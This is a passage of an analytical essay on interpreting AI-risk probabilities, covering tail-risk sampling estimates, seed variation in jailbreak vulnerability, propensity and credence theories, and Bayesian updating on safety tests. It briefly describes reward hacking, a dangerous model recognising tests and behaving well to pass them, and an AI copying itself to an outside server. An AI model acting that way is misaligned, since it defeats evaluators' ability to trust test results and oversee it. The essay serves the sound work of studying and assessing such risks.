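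Other researchers keep the input fixed and study the chance introduced by sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the highest-scoring token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they altered the model's internal activity to make refusals less likely, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to estimate probabilities for the original. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

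Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. In their main example, a model fine-tuned (trained further) to compare two secret codes securely occasionally writes an insecure comparison. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.15%. ALE works out how fine-tuning changed the model's token probabilities and pushes them the opposite way until failures are common. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The researchers use the token probabilities in those failures to calculate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the size of the push, then extrapolate in a straight line to the rate with no push. The true relationship might not be straight, but 37 of 41 estimates were within a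 factor of three of direct measurements.

Even a very small chance per query matters when people send enough queries. If the queries have independent chances *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*)

With a million queries at one in a million each, that is about 63%.

Developers can't test every query in advance, so Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst ones will be. They measure the probability *p* that each test query elicits the behaviour. The highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, and follow a roughly straight line when −log(−log *p*) is plotted against the logarithm of that number. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their longest forecasts covered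 about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

The best estimator depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) revisit Wu and Hilton's problem with a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Their method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, an older method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. For a catastrophic risk, a developer might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

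All these results depend on the inputs. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kim, Gu and Tiwari (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that a small share of inputs accounted for most failures. So the sampler has a well-defined chance of failure for each input, but an overall failure rate also requires a description of what people will ask.

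### Running the training again

The second set-up is the training process. Developers start from random weights and show the model its data in a random order, and a number called the seed usually determines both. If they ran the same recipe with many seeds and 1% of the runs produced a model with dangerous goals, the process could have a 1% propensity to produce such models. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, but researchers have retrained small models to see how much the results vary.

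The largest such study here is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers took models with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that others had trained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training separately with two further seeds, producing 150 models, and tested them all on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

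Models from the same initial training run were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models with the same data but different initial seeds, hardly more than the 0.779 for models with different data. The data had a larger effect on how often the prompts succeeded overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models. The seeds accounted for the rest.

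Chang and colleagues also repeated one training run twice from its original seed. The vulnerabilities of the resulting models correlated at only 0.844, because graphics processors do not carry out the arithmetic in exactly the same way each time. Some chance therefore remains in the set-up even when the developer records the seed.

Seeds affect other safety measurements too. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), models with the same fine-tuning had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning in three runs with the same training objective. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a researcher with only one run could have got the sign wrong. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when a model in training will start reward hacking, which means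 exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. It gives a distribution of starting times instead of a single time because repeated runs of one recipe differ.

Sometimes the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last part of a half-billion-parameter model to random values and retrained it with 80 different seeds. With a certain mix of data, one group of models scored close to zero on a multiple-choice test because they hadn't learned the answer format. The other group scored 25% or more, at least as well as random guessing, so an average score would describe neither group.

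Larger models may vary less between training runs. Zhao and colleagues found that a model three times the size learned the format every time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that the predictions of larger models drift apart during training and later move closer together again, while those of smaller models never move back together. But these results concern ordinary language and abilities. None of the studies measured how often training produces a dangerous goal, so they support the idea that training has propensities but don't provide the propensity that a safety assessor wants.

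### Weights that already exist

Once training is over, the weights are fixed, and no chance process remains that could decide whether the model has a dangerous goal. The term "dangerous goal" may be too vague to settle some cases, but vagueness is not chance. The probability of a dangerous goal could have been a propensity of 1% before training, but afterwards, if it is a propensity at all, it has to be 0% or 100%.

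The same weights can still have a propensity to produce a harmful output when someone combines them with a prompt and a sampler. A model with a dangerous goal might have only a one-in-a-million chance of revealing it in a given conversation, but whether the finished model has that goal is already fixed. So when Anthropic said it was moderately confident that Mythos Preview had no unknown dispositions that would raise the risk, it can't have been describing a propensity of the finished model.

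### A year of deployment

The fourth set-up is a whole deployment, including the model, its safeguards, its users and whatever happens in the world that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a one in 10 million chance of a harmful output on an ordinary query and a one in 1,000 chance on a risky one. If one query in 100,000 is risky, the overall rate is about 1.1 in 10 million. If the share of risky queries rises to one in 100, perhaps because a new trick spreads online, the overall rate rises about ninetyfold, to about 1 in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

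Developers can estimate the mix of queries from past use, as Jones and colleagues suggest. But Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that users may adapt to a model or find new uses for it. The harm also depends on whether anyone notices the output and what they do about it. On Gillies's theory, such a year has a propensity only if people can describe it as a repeatable set of conditions, and nobody has described it that way. On Miller's theory, the world at the start of the year has a propensity to develop into one where serious harm occurs, but nobody can calculate that propensity from a description of the entire world.

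### Two ways to have a 1% risk

Which set-up the chance belongs to makes a practical difference. If every model has an independent 1% chance of causing harm each year, the chance belongs to the deployment. If instead 1% of trained models cause harm every year and the rest never do, the chance belongs entirely to the training.

| Probability of harm | Every model has a 1% chance each year | 1% of models cause harm every year |
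| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first year | 1% | 1% |
| In the second year, after a harmless first year | 1% | 0% |
| In the second year, after a harmful first year | 1% | 100% |
| At least once in ten years | 9.6% | 1% |

In the first case, an assessor learns nothing about the model from a harmless year, so the risk for the second year stays at 1%. In the second case, a harmless year shows that the model is safe, so the risk falls to zero. The year doesn't help the assessor tell which case is true, because a harmless first year is 99% likely in both. An assessor who thought the two cases equally likely would still think so afterwards, but would now put the risk for the second year at 0.5%.

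Real models probably lie somewhere in between. If 10% of models had a dangerous disposition, and each of those had a 10% chance of causing harm in any year, the annual risk would again start at 1%, but it would fall only to about 0.9% after one harmless year and to about 0.4% after ten. It might not fall at all if a dangerous model could cause harm only after people had given it more access. A developer who says "1%" and wants to lower the figure after a harmless year has to say which of these situations it is assuming.

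### Reasoning from a test result to a goal

The best-known objection to single-case propensities is Humphreys' paradox, which Paul Humphreys published in 1985. His example is a photon that may reach a half-silvered mirror and then pass through it. Let the propensity to reach the mirror be *q*, which is less than 1, and let the propensity to pass through be *p* if the photon reaches the mirror and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through:

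P(reached | passed) = *pq* / (*pq* + 0) = 1

But passing through happens later and cannot affect whether the photon reached the mirror. The photon's propensity to reach the mirror should therefore still be *q*, which is less than 1, so the two answers contradict each other.

Safety assessors face the same difficulty. Suppose training has a 1% propensity to give a model a hidden goal, and a test raises an alarm for 80% of models with the goal and 5% of those without it. The goal can help to produce the alarm, but not the reverse. Yet an assessor who hears an alarm needs the probability of the goal given the alarm, which by Bayes' theorem is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 14%.

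Humphreys discusses three principles for such backward propensities, and none gives that answer. If later events leave the earlier propensity unchanged, it is still 1%. If a conditional propensity measures causal influence, as Fetzer holds, it is 0. If the past is fixed by the time of the alarm, the propensity is 0 or 1. Humphreys concludes that conditional single-case propensities cannot be standard probabilities.

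Miller and another philosopher, Christopher McCurdy, reply that the propensity belongs to the whole arrangement of training and testing, as it stands before training begins. That arrangement has a 0.8% propensity to produce both the goal and an alarm, and a 5.75% propensity to produce an alarm. Dividing the first by the second gives a 14% propensity for the goal given an alarm, and the alarm doesn't have to affect anything that happened before it. In Gillies's long-run version of this reply, if a developer repeated the training and the test many times, about 14% of the models that raised an alarm would have the goal. Humphreys objects that the reply preserves the mathematics by giving up what made a conditional propensity a disposition.

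The economist Max Albert restated the propensity theory in 2007 using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causation. In Pearl's models, arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes. One can attach propensities to the arrow from goal to alarm and calculate the 14% from the whole model, so no arrow from alarm to goal is needed. Albert argues that this restatement also solves the reference class problem, and that someone who has the propensities can make decisions without adding subjective probabilities.

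An assessor could also treat the 14% as a credence, by adopting the known chances as degrees of belief and updating on the alarm. All of these replies give 14%, so the choice between them makes no practical difference in this example. But they all start from the 1%, and nobody has measured how often training produces a hidden goal in a first model.

### Choosing the conditions and measuring the result

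A propensity also depends on what counts as part of the set-up. "Training a large language model", "training one with this company's methods" and "training one with this exact recipe" could each have a different propensity to produce a dangerous goal. This is the reference class problem again, except that the choice is between sets of conditions instead of classes. The details can matter a lot. In *SimHack*, models with the same starting point began reward hacking at very different times when researchers changed the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of attempts.

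A single-case theorist can answer that the right set-up includes everything that affects the outcome. That gives a unique propensity, but a developer doesn't know all of those factors. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, asks whether predicting an event and explaining it require the same reference class. For an AI developer, the two classes could easily differ. Before training, the developer can use only the conditions it knows about, whereas an investigator explaining a failure afterwards might discover that an overlooked batch of data made the failure far more likely.

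A long-run theorist can choose any repeatable conditions and test the resulting claim by repeating them, but frontier training costs too much to repeat for such a test. Chang and colleagues mention ten earlier training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, each taking about 15,000 hours of processor time, and frontier models need far more. Even 100 runs would not reliably reveal a small risk. If the true propensity to produce a model with a dangerous goal were 1%, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 100 models had one. The developer would also need a reliable way to recognise such a goal.

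*Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability* argues that one cannot say what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probability, so propensities can't explain what probability means. A defender might accept this and still hold that propensities exist. Fetzer's *Statistical probabilities* (1974), for example, treats the frequency and propensity theories as rival accounts of how probabilities relate to frequencies. But a developer who took this view would need an independent way to find a propensity's value.

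We can sometimes learn a propensity by calculation, without repeated trials. Softmax, for example, gives the chance of a sampler's next token directly from the scores. An equally good theory of training would let a developer calculate from the training recipe the propensity to produce a dangerous goal, even for a model it planned to train only once. No such theory exists yet, so nobody can check a 1% estimate of that propensity by calculation or by counting outcomes.

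## Degrees of belief and how far evidence fixes them

On the credence reading, anyone who can say how strongly they believe something can give it a probability. An engineer can be 1% confident that a finished model has a dangerous goal without a class of cases to count or a repeatable set-up. But a second engineer can look at the same model and be 60% confident that it does.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the betting account of credences in the 1920s and 1930s, showed that credences must follow the rules of probability if their owner is to avoid a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone pays 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a model is dangerous, and 97 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is safe. Together the tickets cost $1.02 and pay back one dollar whether or not the model is dangerous. Any two credences that add up to 100% avoid this loss, whether they are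 5% and 95% or 60% and 40%.

De Finetti required only this consistency, which philosophers call coherence. As Devanesan (2023) points out in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, a coherent person could be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, whatever the evidence, as long as they are 1% sure that it won't. A safety assessor therefore needs some reason beyond coherence to prefer one number to another.

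### Matching belief to chance

One such reason is knowledge of an objective chance. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), proposed a rule that he called the Principal Principle:

C(*A* | *XE*) = *x*

Here *C* is any reasonable set of starting credences, *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at a certain time is *x*, and *E* is any "admissible" evidence. Evidence is admissible if it bears on *A* only through *A*'s chance. This means that someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and has no more direct information about it, should have a credence in the outcome equal to that chance.

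Lewis illustrates the rule with a coin that someone will toss at noon. If you are certain that its chance of landing heads is 50%, you should be 50% confident in heads. Learning that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses should make no difference as long as you remain certain of the chance, although Lewis grants that remaining certain may be unreasonable. But if a reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly 100% confident that it did. The testimony is inadmissible because it bears directly on the result.

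The Principle works well for a language model's sampler. If softmax gives a token a 12% chance, an observer who knows this should be 12% confident that the token will come next.

Under the Principle, someone who doesn't know the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence in it. Lewis imagines someone who gives 27% credence to a 50% chance of heads, 22% to a 35% chance and 51% to an 80% chance. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%. The person has to supply the weights, because the Principle only determines how to combine them with the chances.

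For a first model, the safety probability depends heavily on how the assessor weights the hypotheses. Suppose an assessor thinks that training had a 0.1%, a 1% or a 20% chance of producing a dangerous goal, and gives these hypotheses weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The weighted average is about 2.4%. A colleague who gives them weights of 60%, 39% and 1% gets 0.65%. Both follow the Principle, and almost all of the difference comes from the weight each gives to the 20% hypothesis.

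Another problem is that once training is over, the chance that the model has a dangerous goal is 0 or 1, because, as Lewis writes, "What's past is no longer chancy." An assessor who is 2% confident that this chance is 1 gets an average chance of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, which is the 2% they started with. The chance before training would be a better source for a prior, but nobody has measured it.

### A patient's three per cent

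Doctors routinely apply a group's record to one person whose own chance they don't know. *Epidemiological Evidence* (Fuller, 2020) discusses a decision aid for patients considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In one low-risk population, 3% of people would have a heart attack within ten years without the drug, and 2% with it. Doctors commonly say the patient's own risk is 3% and the statin lowers it, as if the number were a property of the patient's body.

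Fuller thinks this way of speaking treats the risk as a propensity, and doubts that the studies support doing so. Heart attacks may not be a matter of chance. Three people in a hundred might be certain to have one and the other 97 certain not to, in which case a 3% risk would be wrong for everybody.

Fuller compares two ways of arriving at 3%. We can work out the chance of rolling grey on a hundred-sided die with three grey faces by examining the die, but to judge whether a hidden ball drawn from an urn is grey, we have to rely on what we know about the other balls. Medical studies give doctors this second kind of evidence, since they provide information about other patients. Fuller therefore concludes that 3% is the credence a doctor should have about the patient, given the study and no other relevant information. To decide on treatment, the doctor can compare this with the 2% credence for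 a patient who takes the statin.

A finished AI model is like the hidden ball, so Fuller's account explains well what a 1% risk means for such a model. But Fuller admits that part of the problem remains, because the doctor's number still comes from facts about the population, not about the person.

Devanesan thinks that remaining part is the real problem. A patient may also be a smoker, a diabetic or an athlete, and each of those groups has its own rate of heart attacks. Calling the rates credences doesn't help the doctor choose which to adopt. This is the reference class problem, which Hájek had already found in subjective theories of probability.

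It is especially hard to assign probabilities to the effects of combinations. A doctor may know how each of two drugs affects a disease, but not whether their effects add up, cancel out or cause harm when a patient takes both. Devanesan says that without evidence about the interaction, the doctor can't rationally adopt any credence. An AI developer could be in the same position with a model that can work unsupervised for days and is unusually good at hacking, if each earlier model had only one of those abilities.

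Devanesan recommends building a causal model of how the factors work together, using it to estimate the individual's propensity, and setting one's credence to match. This is good advice where the science exists. But a doctor whose patient already takes both drugs has to decide whether to stop one of them, and can't wait for a credence that everyone would accept. And an assessor's 1% can't match a finished AI model's propensity to have a dangerous goal, because that propensity is either 0 or 1. Fuller seems right about what the number means, and Devanesan seems right about what makes it hard to choose.

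### One record and two rival views

People who start with different credences often come to agree as evidence accumulates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that this won't happen for catastrophes without precedent. It defines a probability as canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because routine observations and the mechanics of orbits push everyone towards a similar estimate. The essay argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, for these reasons:

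1. A view on which AI leads to disaster and a view on which it goes well both predict the record so far, in which AI has advanced without a catastrophe.
2. The likelihood ratio between the two views therefore stays close to 1, and the prior decides the result.
3. The prior depends on a person's framework, because a hypothesis that is simple to state in one framework may be complicated in another.
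4. New evidence may not bring the two sides together, because they can read the same event in opposite directions.
5. Some catastrophes are so loosely defined that the two sides may be giving probabilities to different events.

According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's priors in place. That would be true of a pessimist who expects no harm until models reach some level that they still haven't reached, but not of one who thinks harm could come in any year. For example, someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% a year gives a 37% probability to a hundred harmless years and about 1 in 23,000 to a thousand, so a thousand harmless years would be strong evidence against their estimate.

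Rival views also make predictions about more than catastrophes, such as how often models deceive their users or whether further training removes bad behavior. People can adjust either view until it fits everything observed so far, but the versions that made wrong predictions still lose probability, and the view as a whole loses some with them. The essay's main theorem shows how far apart the views' probabilities can remain if the evidence doesn't discriminate between the views, but it doesn't prove that the evidence about AI fails to do so.

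If the likelihood ratio is close to 1, Bayes' theorem implies that the posterior odds are close to the prior odds. The essay then explains the prior by comparing frameworks to programming languages. In the theory it uses, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. Suppose a high-risk hypothesis is ten bits shorter than a low-risk one in one language and ten bits longer in another. The prior odds between the two hypotheses would then differ by a factor of about a million from one language to the other. Including moderate hypotheses may not reduce this difference, since a change of language might make a whole group of high-risk hypotheses simpler to describe.

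This disagreement is limited, because translating from one language to another takes a fixed number of bits. So the essay rejects the idea that any number is as good as any other. But it only assumes that the real views about AI differ so much in complexity, and nobody has written either view as a program to check.

The essay illustrates opposite readings with a new model that discovers many zero-day exploits, which are ways of attacking software through flaws that the software's makers don't know about. One side concludes that the risk has gone up because AI's abilities are growing faster than human control over them, while the other concludes that it has gone down because they expect the shock to lead to regulation. These are different effects of the same event. Both sides could accept that both effects exist, disagree about which is larger, and then watch what governments did.

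Such disagreements may close slowly. The essay treats the gap between the two sides as a random walk, in which some observations widen the gap and others narrow it. If every step is the same size and 40% of observations widen the gap, a gap of ten steps takes an average of 50 observations to close. If 49% widen it, the average is 500. If more than half do, the gap tends to grow. The essay calls the share of disputed evidence "substantial" but doesn't measure it.

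Its criticism of definitions is strongest for phrases such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". No finite period of history can show that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. An investigator could much more easily determine whether a particular model copied itself to an outside server within a year.

The argument is therefore weaker for a single model than for the whole future of AI. If a model finds zero-day exploits, both sides should conclude that it could do more damage, and no government response changes what is in its weights. The essay's remedy, which also suits single models, is for rivals to agree in advance on an observable warning sign and on how seeing it would change their estimates. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, but a laboratory test result could also be the sign.

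### Ten tests of one model

Suppose two assessors agree that a dangerous model would pass a certain kind of test with probability 0.95, that a safe model would always pass, and that the results of ten such tests are independent. One assessor starts with a 50% credence that the model is dangerous and the other with 1%. The model passes all ten tests.

A dangerous model would do this with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so both assessors multiply their odds of danger by 0.60. The first assessor's odds fall from 1:1 to 0.60:1, which lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 37%. The second's probability falls from 1% to about 0.6%. They saw the same evidence and interpreted it the same way, but they still disagree about as much as before.

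Better tests would make a large difference:

| Probability that a dangerous model passes each test | After ten passes, starting from 50% | After ten passes, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 37% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The first assessor would need 90 passes in a row on the weakest of these tests, or seven on the strongest, to get down to the 1% at which the second began. More or better tests can bring a high prior down to a low probability, but the two assessors' odds still differ by a factor of 99 as long as the model keeps passing.

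A safe model always passes in this example, so one failed test would end the disagreement by making both assessors certain that the model is dangerous. Before testing, the first assessor puts the probability of at least one failure at about 20%, and the second puts it at 0.4%. Their views therefore lead to different predictions about this model, which, according to the essay, rival views about catastrophe fail to do.

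The assessors also had to agree on 0.95. If one assessor thought a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well, they would replace 0.95 with 1 and learn nothing from the ten passes. The essay's argument would then apply to a single model after all. The calculation would also fail if the tests shared a mistaken assumption, because ten passes might then be hardly better evidence than one.

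### A range in place of a point

If the evidence doesn't determine whether the prior should be 1% or 50%, perhaps an assessor should not choose either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes models in which a person's belief is a set of probability functions instead of one. It compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and update it on new evidence by the usual rule. If the members' priors ranged from 1% to 50%, their probabilities after the ten tests would range from about 0.6% to 37%.

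The economist John Maynard Keynes denied in 1921 that people can give every probability a numerical value, according to the encyclopedia's *Historical appendix*. The philosopher Mark Kaplan has argued that a person with weak evidence shouldn't have precise credences, because they wouldn't properly reflect that evidence. On this view, even an assessor with unlimited time and perfect self-knowledge might have only a range of probabilities.

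An example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows what a single probability can leave out. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities explains both. Someone who allows probabilities to be ranges can say that red has a probability of one third, blue has a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds, and people prefer to bet where they know the odds.

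Ranges have to be fairly narrow to be useful. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses how someone with a very wide range may be unable to learn. Suppose the committee contains every prior between 0 and 1. After the ten tests, a member who started at about 94% is at 90%, but other members now hold every other value between 0 and 1, so the committee's range hasn't changed. It wouldn't change after a million passes either. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids the problem. A committee that started between 1% and 50%, for instance, would be between about 0.006% and 0.6% after a hundred passes. But whoever chose that range needs a reason for excluding the priors above 50%.

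A range of probabilities can also leave a decision open. Suppose delaying a release costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million if the model is dangerous. Delay makes sense if the probability of danger is above 2%, but a range of 0.6% to 37% includes values above and below that threshold. A cautious developer could act on the upper end, much as some engineers judge software by the worst prior that fits their assumptions.

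The philosopher Adam Elga objects that people whose credences are ranges can turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers you two bets on a proposition, one after the other. On the first, you lose $10 if the proposition is true and win $15 if it is false. On the second, you win $15 if it is true and lose $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if your credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in that range, so you could apparently refuse both. A defender of ranges can add a rule against refusing both, but then whether you should take the second bet depends on whether you took the first, even though you have learned nothing new about the proposition.

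In a safety report, a range at least shows readers how much the result depends on the prior. Someone who saw only "0.6%" might think the ten tests had established that figure, when most of the reassurance came from the prior.

### Harms that nobody has described

All of these calculations start from an event that somebody has named. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that risk analysts often can't get this far with frontier AI, because nobody has thought of many of its possible harms. The paper treats this as a harder problem than the one the economist Frank Knight described, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. It argues that people have to describe the events before they can assign probabilities to them.

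Their starting point is a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from the catastrophes that occur:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If a catastrophe happens once in 200 years on average and costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs to treat, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. For a new kind of AI accident, analysts may have no idea how often it would happen or how large the loss would be.

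Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine and publish the estimates, then commission another story. They take the idea from a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could work out which nearby buildings and workers they covered.

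A person can give a probability to a harm without describing how it would come about. "This model causes more than $1 billion of damage within a year" is a clear enough event, and so is "it does so in a way that nobody has thought of". Carpenter and colleagues note that not every probability theorist accepts the formal requirements they cite, and mention de Finetti as an exception. In practice, though, hardly any evidence bears on a harm nobody has imagined, and people who add up the probabilities of the scenarios on a list may forget to allow for scenarios that aren't on it.

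Suppose an assessor lists four ways a model could cause serious harm and gives each a probability of 0.1%. The total is at most 0.4%. If a colleague then thinks of a fifth, equally probable way, the total rises to as much as 0.5%, although nothing about the model has changed. An assessor who had set aside 0.3% for unlisted harms could have moved 0.1 percentage points of that to the new scenario and kept the same total. There is no formula for how much to set aside, but a record of how often colleagues think of new scenarios would give some indication.

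The more details a story contains, the less probable it becomes. The chance of a bomb on one street corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday is almost zero. Underwriters need the probability of a wider group of similar attacks, so somebody has to decide which details to ignore. This is another form of the reference class problem, and Carpenter and colleagues recognise that it is an open question.

### Numbers that governments act on

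A developer can use its own credences to decide where to spend its safety budget, but asking the public to accept a risk because of them needs a stronger justification. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base costly policies on estimates of the risk of human extinction. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they say that a government that restricts what people can do owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept.

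Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster might justify a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but they think we can learn nothing from past extinctions and industrial revolutions about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how an asteroid's size affects the damage it would do, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They think a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs a count or a theory to support it, and has only avoided explaining what that support is.

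Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Words such as "negligible" also express probabilities, and readers interpret them differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about probability. Hickman thinks numbers help people see where they disagree and what would change their minds, and that policymakers can learn more from the warning signs forecasters identify than from the headline figure.

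Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but says they would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the power grid. They think such an attack is 1% likely. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already comes to one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the same person had said "negligible", "more worrying" and "unlikely".

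This is a good reason to state a credence as a number, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to share that credence. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and a developer could do this for a single model. For example, it could publish a prior of 5% that the model is dangerous and a 20% probability that a dangerous model would pass all its tests. Together, these give a probability of about 1% that the model is dangerous after it passes. A regulator who thought the prior should be 20% could redo the calculation and get about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still ask how the developer arrived at its 5% prior.

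## Mechanistic evidence in place of a track record

A developer could defend a 5% prior by explaining how it trained the model and what it found inside the model. This is mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a system came about or how it works, not how often similar systems have failed. The clearest example is the asteroid that Narayanan and Kapoor used.

### An asteroid with a measured orbit

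In December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. On 18 February 2025, NASA put the probability that it would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest figure it had given for an object of that size or larger. Six days later, it lowered the figure to 0.004%. NASA did not get either number by counting how many earlier asteroids had hit or missed.

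Astronomers measure an asteroid's position against the stars on many nights. Each measurement has a small error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. A computer uses the laws of gravity to project a large sample of these orbits into the future. The impact probability is the share of the sampled orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how well each fits the measurements.

Suppose, to simplify, that the asteroid is equally likely to cross any point on a line 1 million kilometres long, and that Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The probability of impact is about 1.3%. If better measurements shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%. If they then shorten it to 100,000 kilometres and Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero. The impact probability for 2024 YR4 rose and then fell sharply in much the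 same way, although the asteroid's path did not change.

The asteroid was already on course either to hit or to miss, so the 3.1% was a credence. But any astronomer with the same data would have reached nearly the same credence, which is why *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* treats asteroid risks as canonical.

This calculation still depends on a track record, but one of measurements and predictions rather than impacts. Astronomers know how large their errors usually are because they have made millions of measurements, and they trust the theory because it has predicted the paths of planets, spacecraft and other asteroids. To calculate a comparable probability for an AI model, a developer would need a tested theory of how training produces goals, measurements of this particular model, and a record of how large the errors in such measurements usually are.

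### Mechanisms and differences in medicine

Medicine is a closer comparison, because doctors often understand part of a mechanism. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes evidence both that the cause changes how often the effect occurs and that some mechanism links them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. Patients who take a drug might live longer only because richer patients are more likely to take it, but a known mechanism makes that explanation less plausible. A drug with a helpful mechanism might also have a harmful side effect that cancels out the benefit, which only a comparison of patients with and without the drug would reveal.

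Some critics think this Russo-Williamson thesis is too strict. In Vienna in 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. The death rate among mothers in the clinic fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Many of his colleagues rejected his explanation, partly because he could not offer a mechanism they found credible, but the fall in deaths was reason enough for them to wash their hands.

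Relying on mechanisms alone can be worse. A mechanism often shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Knowing that statins lower cholesterol gives a doctor reason to expect fewer heart attacks, but it took studies of patients to show that the risk fell from 3% to 2%. When two mechanisms have opposite effects, the direction of the overall effect depends on which is larger. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms. In a large trial, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

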